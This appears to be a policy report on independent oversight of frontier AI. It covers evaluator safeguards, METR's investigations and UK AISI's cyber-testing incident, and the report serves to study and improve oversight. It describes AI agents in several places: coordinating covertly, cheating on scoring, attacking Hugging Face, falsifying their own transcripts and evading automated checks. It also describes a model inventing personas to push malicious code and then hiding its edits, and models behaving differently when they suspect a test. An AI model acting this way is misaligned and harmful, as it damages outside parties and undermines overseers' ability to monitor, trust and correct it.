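AISI is also close to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer. The critics of CAISI's new arrangement worry about much the same closeness, but in Britain it seems to have brought influence without stopping publication. During CAISI's reported halt, UK AISI kept publishing its findings, including unflattering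 ones about an OpenAI model. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but don't credit CAISI with any.

An evaluator can therefore have access to the prime minister and still do useful, public work. Its ability to publish an unwelcome result and keep its staff afterwards matters more. This is easier for AISI than for CAISI, because most of the companies AISI criticises are American and a bad result does less harm to British industry. A damaging finding about Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be a harder test. AISI's record is good in large part because ministers have so far let it work, and a later government might not.

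### Safeguards and what each protects against

Governments have used a few legal protections to keep other public bodies independent, each of which guards against a different kind of pressure. Most of them would suit an AI evaluator.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the director, with dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity | Removal over an unwelcome finding or a past employer | Ministers leave the post empty or go around the director |
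| Legal duty to publish | Buried results, or selective publication | Officials classify too much or ignore the duty |
| Separate budget, set for several years | Cuts as punishment, and dependence on companies' gifts | The legislature cuts the budget itself |
| Oversight by the legislature | Secret rules and unexplained changes | Members lack the votes, clearance or expertise to get answers |
| Several agencies with different superiors | One official stopping all the work, or a customer judging its own supplier | Duplication, gaps and disputes over who is in charge |

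A fixed term would have made it harder to remove Burns after four days. The law should also specify who takes over when the post is vacant and for how long, because a fixed term would not have filled the vacancy after Fall left. A fixed term may offer less protection in the United States, where presidents have challenged limits on their power to dismiss officials, than in countries where such limits are settled.

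The Pentagon's weapons tester shows the limits of a duty to publish. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews new weapons from within the department that buys them, and the law requires the office to put its annual reports to Congress online. In 2026 the office took all its public reports off its website, including some that had been there for years. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together the American military's weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier ordered cuts that removed about 74% of the office's staff and nearly 80% of its budget.

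The law did not keep the reports online, but critics could point to a clear breach of it. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), two members of Congress accepted that some findings must stay secret but argued that, for more than 40 years, Congress had intended there to be an unclassified report. CAISI's critics had no comparable rule to cite when its reports stopped. A law governing an AI evaluator could go further by setting a deadline for each report, requiring written reasons for anything withheld, requiring that cleared members of the legislature receive the full version, and letting a court order publication.

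The cuts at the weapons tester also show why an auditor's funding needs separate protection. In 2026 CAISI had about $15 million, of which $10 million was its regular funding and $5 million came from a $10 million loan spread over two years, so a third of its funding was temporary. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise its funding to $20 million and write its current duties into law. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. Putting the duties into law may matter as much as the extra money, because the administration could otherwise hand CAISI's work to other agencies without asking Congress.

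Legislators did ask about CAISI and the administration's wider policy. Budd wrote in June and Khanna in August, while five Democratic senators asked how the administration decided to limit access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). An agency can ignore a letter, but a committee has more power if it can summon the director, see classified results and withhold funding until it gets an answer. The committee also needs staff who understand the tests, or the agency can overwhelm it with technical detail.

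The June order divides the tests among the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, so no single agency controls them. But all three answer to the same president, and CISA had lost a third of its staff. A second evaluator offers more protection if it answers to somebody else, such as the legislature or another country's government. AISI's part in the Kimi K3 study is a small example, because an American official would find it harder to suppress a result that a British institute also held. If a company supplies the armed forces, the lead tester of its models should at least sit outside the defence ministry and borrow the ministry's specialists when needed.

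These protections would keep an evaluator honest, but ministers could still ignore it, as they seem to have done with CAISI in June. The law could require the responsible minister to reply in writing within a few weeks when the evaluator reports a serious danger, and to publish as much of the reply as security allows.

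## What independent evaluation organisations can do

An independent evaluator answers to neither a minister nor a developer's shareholders, so it can publish findings that embarrass either. But it usually has no legal right of access and depends on developers to grant it, as several did in 2026. Much of what the public knows about how that access worked concerns one organisation, METR, and comes from its own reports, whose weaknesses it describes unusually frankly.

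### The main organisations

METR is an American non-profit that studies whether AI models could slip out of human control. In a progress report, METR (2025) described its work on measuring what models can do on their own, measuring how well automated monitors catch misbehaviour, and assessing risk. It is funded by donations and takes no fee from developers for its assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. Its project teams are small. Three people ran its best-known investigation of 2026, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on a later assessment of Anthropic.

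Apollo Research focuses on deception, such as whether a model hides what it is doing or deliberately does badly on a test. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job of an evaluator, with Apollo approaching that level.

Other organisations have a narrower focus. SecureBio works on biological risks, and Redwood Research works on controlling models that may not be trustworthy. The security companies Irregular and Grey Swan work on cyberattacks and attacks on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR. Some of the smaller groups belong to the AI Evaluators Forum.

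AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, develops standards and policy for auditing but does not audit developers itself. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, runs the institute.

A non-profit like METR depends on developers for access but not for income. A commercial firm may also hope to sell them more work.

### Four companies examined at once

In February 2026 METR began studying the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. Each also gave METR unpublished information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving.

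METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, concluded that the AI agents it assessed plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong security and monitoring. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

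METR didn't need the companies' approval for the report as a whole, which it considered an improvement on some earlier agreements. But each company could remove or anonymise its own unpublished information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also drop out silently at any point before it approved any of its information for release, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left.

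METR also acknowledged that it left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A government can learn from such a report that the industry has a problem, but not which company to inspect first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months later METR had a much harder case. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of the exercises (30–40%, by one estimate) were unintentionally impossible to solve in the permitted way.

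About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and set up a shared message board. Over several days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to get a passing score by cheating. On 11 July hundreds of them began attacking the model-hosting company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

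The details come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI and METR agreed the terms on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended. The investigators had seven questions to answer, including which models had taken part, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide what they did. Six resembled questions METR had already published as a template for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the exercises had contributed to the behaviour. They had, and the question was fair, but it was also the one most likely to shift some of the blame away from OpenAI's models.

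OpenAI set the period to be examined as 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. This period excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which began in May, and their further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. An inquiry into OpenAI's security would need to cover those later break-ins, though one limited to Hugging Face's losses could reasonably stop on 13 July.

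METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free model credits. OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the report and commented on drafts four times. In response, METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. The private version of the report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest.

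METR secured two protections. It could describe the scope and terms of the work, and it put a statement at the front of the report on whether OpenAI had made any important undisclosed cuts. METR said there were none.

### Why the return visits mattered

The investigators were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. During that visit OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They couldn't tell how much was missing. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but said they could go ahead without it as long as the report explained the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, which was quicker, and invited them back for two more days.

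On the second visit, they tested how complete the transcripts were by picking random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They found the writer for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

OpenAI then collected a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts, and invited the investigators back for a third visit on 15 and 16 August. When METR repeated the check with 100 random messages, it found the exact action behind 93 of them. It estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

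On the third visit, the investigators also made one of their most important findings, that some agents had falsified the record of their actions in their own transcripts. METR found at least 96 such transcripts, all containing obvious, small-scale tests of the technique. If the investigators had left for good on 31 July, as planned, they would have missed this and would not have known what share of the evidence they had.

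OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits and data, but it did not have to offer either. A government that commissions an investigation should give the investigators the right to return until they can estimate how much of the record they have seen.

### What METR added and what it could not check

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, found that OpenAI's report contained one important new fact and some sensible plans but otherwise mostly confirmed what people already knew. It found little reflection on OpenAI's decisions or safety culture, and judged METR's report far more revealing. OpenAI drew on METR's findings for its own account, so the two reports are not entirely separate.

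METR mainly added a detailed account of how the agents behaved as a group. Some coordinated hundreds of others, and some accepted near-certain failure at their own task to run an experiment that might help the rest. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, and occasionally considered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human, but none did.

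The table sets METR's findings beside the related questions it left open, either because OpenAI had excluded them or because the evidence was inadequate.

| Subject | What METR found | What remained unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers | About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model and 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on public release | Whether the agents used the same message board to attack anyone else |
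| Their motives | Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scoring system | How training had produced this behaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances |
| Concealment | Agents often tried to evade automated checks but rarely discussed hiding from people | Whether more skilful falsification had escaped notice |
| Earlier events | Agents were already leaving each other messages on 26 June | OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical to the incident happened between then and 6 July |
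| OpenAI's response | Not examined | Whether its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were adequate |

The investigators also could not query the research model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR could study only what the model had already done.

A regulator deciding whether OpenAI can safely resume such tests would probably care most about the last row. METR never had the chance to investigate that, so its report isn't evidence that the company has fixed the problem.

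### Using AI to read the evidence

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, so a single one could be several times the length of *War and Peace*. Three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, sorted the messages and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators themselves read many of the messages, along with selected passages from the transcripts.

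This was the same OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5% of the attackers. METR did not catch it lying, but admitted that it might have missed a lie.

The model made mistakes. One copy overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. An early scan for deception missed all the falsified entries, and a later scan designed to find them still missed some.

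GPT-5.6 Sol's accounts also tended to reflect the attacking agents' point of view. In one case, an agent had sent a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to check, its answer suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

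METR thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Both claims are probably true. The incident involved more text than any human team could read, and future incidents may well involve more. Investigators could reduce the risk by having another company's model analyse a sample of the evidence and comparing the results, if the developer agreed to share its data that way. They should also read some passages chosen at random, as METR did, because a model that picks the passages can influence a careful reader's conclusions even if everything it writes is accurate.

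AI reading is also expensive. METR's credits came to about $67,000 a day, and the six-day total equalled 4% of CAISI's regular annual funding.

### The critics and METR's reply

METR's investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They admitted in a footnote that this concern had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions. They gave no examples, so readers can't tell whether it led to minor changes in wording or the removal of whole passages.

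Leicht supports this kind of investigation but complains that the evaluators got "all of six days" and then had to explain what they had not been allowed to do. The exercise was voluntary, and Leicht does not consider it a system of governance.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) answers no, because METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. The article quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

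The investigators addressed the general worry in advance. They stood by their substantive claims, and said that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had brought them in while its own inquiry was still going on. They considered the work a strong precedent. The report supports them to some extent, since a company that fully controlled the text would be unlikely to publish so much about its agents cheating, falsifying records and ignoring their own doubts. But their reply does not answer Gyges's point about authority, because OpenAI decided what the investigation covered and could have declined to hold one.

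Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing in a personal capacity, that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science could support it. Companies don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Auditors therefore have to rely on judgement, which makes it very important that other people can see the evidence behind it.

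### The case for placing evaluators inside companies

Leicht wants the American government to go further and have outside evaluators permanently based at every leading developer. A few people from an organisation such as METR would work in the company's offices, read its internal messages and logs, and question its executives. They would investigate incidents, assess safety practices continuously, and have somebody in government to call if they saw serious danger. Decisions about how to train a model can create risks long before there is a product to test, and an evaluator who arrives just before release will miss them.

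He gives four reasons for using independent organisations instead of officials.

The first is skill. Leicht thinks the American government lacks the expertise, while independent evaluators are among the best in the field. This argument is stronger in the United States than in Britain, where AISI has built a capable public team. America's CAISI has done good work too, but after its upheavals in 2026, the government would have good reason to call METR if it needed to place evaluators inside a developer within a month.

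The second is neutrality between agencies. Several parts of the American government were competing over AI policy in 2026. If the government builds a team in one department and another department wins, it may waste the team's skills. An outside organisation can work for whichever agency wins. It may also become reluctant to offend any of them, just as METR has been careful not to put off the companies.

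Leicht's third argument is that evaluators already get on with the developers' safety staff, know their jargon and can tell a joke from a warning. Leicht predicts that staff would stop posting in an internal chat channel if government security officials joined it. This is plausible, and it fits METR's experience at OpenAI, where nine researchers talked to the investigators in some depth during a very busy period. But Gyges regards these same relationships as a conflict of interest.

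The fourth reason is that independent evaluators would keep the state at a distance from developers. Leicht compares putting government officials inside private companies to the Chinese Communist Party's practice, and prefers a layer of separation. Evaluators could not command anyone, and the government would have to make a separate decision before acting on their findings. This is the best of the four arguments for readers who fear that a government might misuse access to powerful models.

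Leicht's own plan would provide little of this separation, however. Since Congress seemed unlikely to pass a law soon, Leicht proposed that the White House tell developers what it wanted and rely on their fear of what might happen if they refused. The evaluators would then depend on the president's staff for access. Leicht calls this "objectionable" and would prefer legislation, but thinks it better than waiting. A court order or a published request would at least leave a record of who had sent the evaluators and what they were supposed to find out.

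### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has begun a voluntary version of this arrangement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to it in September 2026 and later proposed a law that would require leading developers to host evaluators. In October the company announced that it had given six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings but cannot stop them from publishing their conclusions.

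The new terms differ clearly from older ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement made before the October announcement. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto their review or delete any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change while the company checked the text.

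In its first large assessment with greater access, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

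The public cannot properly check these figures. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because, Anthropic said, it could help competitors move faster. This is a reasonable concern, since the evidence was about how to build better models more quickly. METR was able to tell readers about the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust, which Cotra had warned about six weeks earlier.

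Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even inside Anthropic, METR lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models. "Employee-like" access is much better than a week of testing a chatbot, but it still leaves the developer in control of some of the evidence.

### Capture

Capture occurs when an overseer drifts towards the interests of those it oversees. METR's record is evidence against the simplest version, in which an evaluator flatters a company to keep its access. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automated AI research and publicly concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case (METR, 2026). Among other faults, it found that a staff survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.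 Anthropic still invited METR into its offices a few months later.

In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The second finding suggests that METR was not just trying to please the company.

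The subtler danger is that evaluators' wish to be invited back will affect what they investigate and how hard they press. METR has said in two reports that its relations with companies influenced its judgement calls. Disclosing this pressure does not remove it, but it does make METR more trustworthy than an organisation that claims to feel none.

Leicht believes a government mandate would remove most of the pressure on evaluators to be friendly, because companies could not send them away. That should work where the pressure comes from needing access, provided the company can't replace a strict evaluator with a gentler one. A mandate would do less about friendships between evaluators and company staff. Leicht suggests rotating evaluators between companies, as other industries do, but this helps only if the new evaluators don't already know the staff, and in a field this small many of them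 will.

Leicht therefore accepts that officials would have to oversee the evaluators, which takes some expertise inside government. That weakens the first argument, because a government that hands over the whole job for lack of expertise can't supervise it properly. Oversight would need far fewer people than a full testing agency, but they would have to know enough to notice when an evaluator had asked the wrong question.

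### Too few evaluators

Leicht says that independent evaluators can "hire and scale quickly", but also that they do not yet amount to an ecosystem. The second claim is easier to support. Giving a team of six to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 skilled people, not counting cover for rotation, leave or incident investigations elsewhere. METR's assessment of Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks and answered one main question. The central estimate given earlier for a government team is 48 person-weeks to test one model for one threat.

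Depending on one organisation also carries risks. If METR misjudges how well monitoring works, it may repeat the mistake at every company it visits. It is also a tempting target for thieves because it learns secrets from several competitors. METR (2026) has disclosed two security incidents, though it believes neither exposed sensitive information. A government would also have few alternatives if METR fell out with a developer or lost its best people to one.

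New organisations will take time to build. Anthropic is in early talks with several more possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Until more teams can lead an investigation, smaller ones could repeat parts of METR's work. OpenAI did this by checking METR's estimate of the missing transcripts on a larger sample, and it handed over more data because of the result. GPT-5.6 Sol produced METR's figures on why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and METR had no time to inspect them in detail, so an outside group could check those too.

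## Giving auditors access and keeping the testing secure

An outside group could check METR's figures on the Hugging Face attack only if OpenAI agreed to hand over its transcripts. Governments also depend on developers for access. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI couldn't use its budget and expertise to test the model before release because it didn't have the model.

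Developers also have reasons to be careful about whom they give access to. Thieves can steal more from an auditor that holds more, and a test of dangerous abilities can hurt outsiders if it goes wrong. In 2026, thieves stole from METR, and a model that AISI was testing attacked outsiders.

### What each kind of access reveals

Suppose a new model scores poorly on a test of whether it can help somebody make a biological weapon. An auditor who sees only the score and the answers can easily spot a refusal, but may not be able to tell whether the model gave a bad answer deliberately or because it lacked the knowledge.

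The model's hidden reasoning may show whether a low score reflects its real ability. If the model wrote that it knew the right step and would leave it out, the auditor has found a problem that wasn't visible in the score. If the reasoning shows confusion, the low score is more believable. Written reasoning can be incomplete or wrong, so it isn't conclusive, but it is better evidence than the answers alone.

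An auditor with access to the weights can test the model's ability more directly by training it a little on similar questions and running the test again. A large jump in the score would suggest the model already had the knowledge. The auditor has to keep the extra training short, or it may teach the model something new.

Training records help auditors explain a model's test score. They might show that the developer removed biology papers from the training data, which would make a low score on a biology test unsurprising. If they show that the model trained on the test's questions, a high score would be weak evidence of its ability. Deeper access can therefore correct false alarms as well as false reassurance, so it also benefits a developer whose model is safe.

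Staff interviews and internal documents can show auditors what the company knew and did. An engineer might mention that the safety team ran a harder version of the test, got a worrying result and left it out of the report. No test of the model would reveal that. Employees can only speak openly if their contracts allow it, so Anthropic let its staff share confidential information for eight weeks for METR's review of Anthropic's earlier cyber incidents. It also supplied transcripts.

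### A search for a planted flaw

In the best-known experiment on how access affects an audit, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025).

The aim concerned reward models, which developers use in training to score another model's answers. A reward model can have flaws, such as scoring answers higher for some irrelevant feature. Marks and colleagues taught their model about a list of such flaws, using documents written for the purpose, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited other flaws that it had only read about, which suggested that it had picked up a general aim of pleasing reward models, beyond the habits that training had rewarded.

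The four teams did not know the hidden aim or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the training data, tried to provoke odd behaviour, and used interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal signals. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find the aim.

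The result is consistent with access mattering, but four teams is a very small sample. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less skill or worse luck, it had a one-in-four chance of being the team with the least access. The three successful teams all had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. The training data may also have made the job unusually easy, because it contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. A developer whose model picked up a bad aim by accident would probably have no such documents.

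The experiment also used only one model, with one deliberately planted flaw. It can't show how often auditors would miss a subtler flaw or mistakenly find one in a model without any. It is still a good reason to ask for training data and weights when the audit concerns a model's aims. An auditor who has only the model's outputs should at least not treat a failure to find a hidden aim as evidence that there isn't one.

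### When a model recognises a test

Outputs are even weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested, because it may behave well in the test but differently in real use. For example, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that knowing they were being evaluated had changed their behaviour.

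Some of AISI's researchers had the same problem later in 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put recent models into simulated cyber exercises to see whether the models would attack people outside the exercise. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because it recognised the simulation so often that they could not trust the results.

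In the same experiments, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did much better than the company's earlier models. But its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, and models generally do not attack when their reasoning includes this suspicion. The researchers concluded that this might explain part of the improvement. An auditor who had seen only the model's actions would have reported that Anthropic had largely solved the problem.

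Bad behaviour in a test is therefore more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that nothing around it is real. That reasoning is a poor excuse, because some models also reason this way when they are doing real work.

Reading the reasoning helps only when the model writes down its suspicions. More realistic tests would help too, and AISI is working on them. Auditors can also look at records of what the model did outside of testing. The developer holds nearly all of those records, which is another reason to give auditors access to a company's logs as well as its models.

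### The four assurance levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor saw and how much it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | Access and trust | Feasible in January 2026? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and mostly assess a particular system | Yes; it matches the best existing practice | Starting point for frontier AI generally |
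| AAL-2 | Auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Within reach | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take less for granted and assess the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | No | Research and early trials |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | No | Research, with trials after those of AAL-3 |

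METR's later work inside Anthropic suggests that parts of AAL-2 are practical, although it did not cover risks across the whole company. An audit can have the access required for a higher level but still be too narrow in scope to qualify for that level.

AAL-4 is much harder, because the auditor would have to show that the company was hiding nothing important. A developer could show an auditor every record of one model and never mention another that it was training in a different data centre. METR needed three visits to OpenAI, and the company's cooperation, just to estimate how complete one collection of transcripts was.

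A government could therefore reasonably require AAL-1 of every frontier developer now and set a date for the leading ones to reach AAL-2. It should not pass a law that depends on AAL-3 or AAL-4, since no auditor could yet comply. It also shouldn't use AAL-1 audits to settle questions on which the company has a strong reason to mislead, such as whether it trained a model past its own danger threshold. At that level, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them.

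Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding that depended on a model having no internet access would lapse the day the developer connected the model to the internet.

To make deeper access acceptable to developers, they suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarise or analyse it for the auditors. This second method needs care, because the AI summaries that METR used at OpenAI contained mistakes, and METR, unlike these auditors, could read the originals.

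### The attacks on METR

METR sorts the material it holds into four grades. The lowest is what it has published, and the next is ordinary access to public models. The third is sensitive access, such as access to hidden reasoning, unreleased models and models with their safeguards off. The highest is the companies' most sensitive secrets, such as how they train their models. METR keeps the top two grades behind internal barriers.

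METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 a researcher with no access to those two grades was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. AI had written the software that controlled the agents, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login check, leaving the server open to the public for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its access key, and the agent provided it.

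Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to run about $600,000 worth of queries on public models, about 50% more than METR used in its whole investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR was slow to notice because it often runs very large tests and was used to the error messages that heavy use produces. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have alerted it and could not set a spending limit on the key.

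METR then cancelled the researcher's access, wiped their laptop and told the developer. It tightened its rules on putting company keys on outside machines, began reviewing the security of any software that researchers make public, and added spending alerts where it could.

METR received a warning in early May that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money, and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving away passwords.

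During the same period, METR had accidentally left open a route to its unpublished test results. The database was supposed to hold only results from public models, but someone had mistakenly added some sensitive data. METR took the system offline early in the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the fault. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had probed that part of the system in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the route.

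The March theft cost more, but the May incident is more worrying for developers. METR's grades and barriers were sensible, but they could not protect data in the wrong place. METR calls both incidents near misses. It has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, hired a head of security and brought in more outside help, and it also planned to hire a full-time security engineer. A small non-profit has to raise the money for this, so a government that wants independent evaluators to hold secrets about frontier models should expect to pay for their security.

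### The British institute's July test

AISI's worst incident was more serious than either of METR's. In late July 2026 the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents try to break into them. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI had given the agents access to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find the limits of what the models could do. Both practices were common among evaluators.

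AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations, across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anybody can inspect and propose changes to. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm.

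Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%. That rate is only a rough guide to how often the model would do this, because the nine runs were not independent of each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

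The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but AISI did not learn of them until 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. It had no system for monitoring the test in real time, so the agents may have been active for up to three days before anyone noticed.

AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable without going outside the exercise. AISI hadn't instructed the agents to leave real people alone, because it had assumed that models trained to behave well wouldn't need the instruction. It also said that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. These mistakes don't fully explain the agent's behavior, since in some runs it did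 the same things even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

### What the model made of its targets

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. To test whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer and the internet were real. They then had the model continue from there, with another program imitating the internet so that nobody could be harmed.

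Once the researchers had added about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues think this fits "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

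Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. An auditor therefore can't find out what a model will do by interviewing it. Hidden reasoning can mislead too, because a monitor that reads it may accept a bad excuse. Anthropic had concluded that one of its own monitors would probably have missed similar behaviour in its earlier incidents for that reason.

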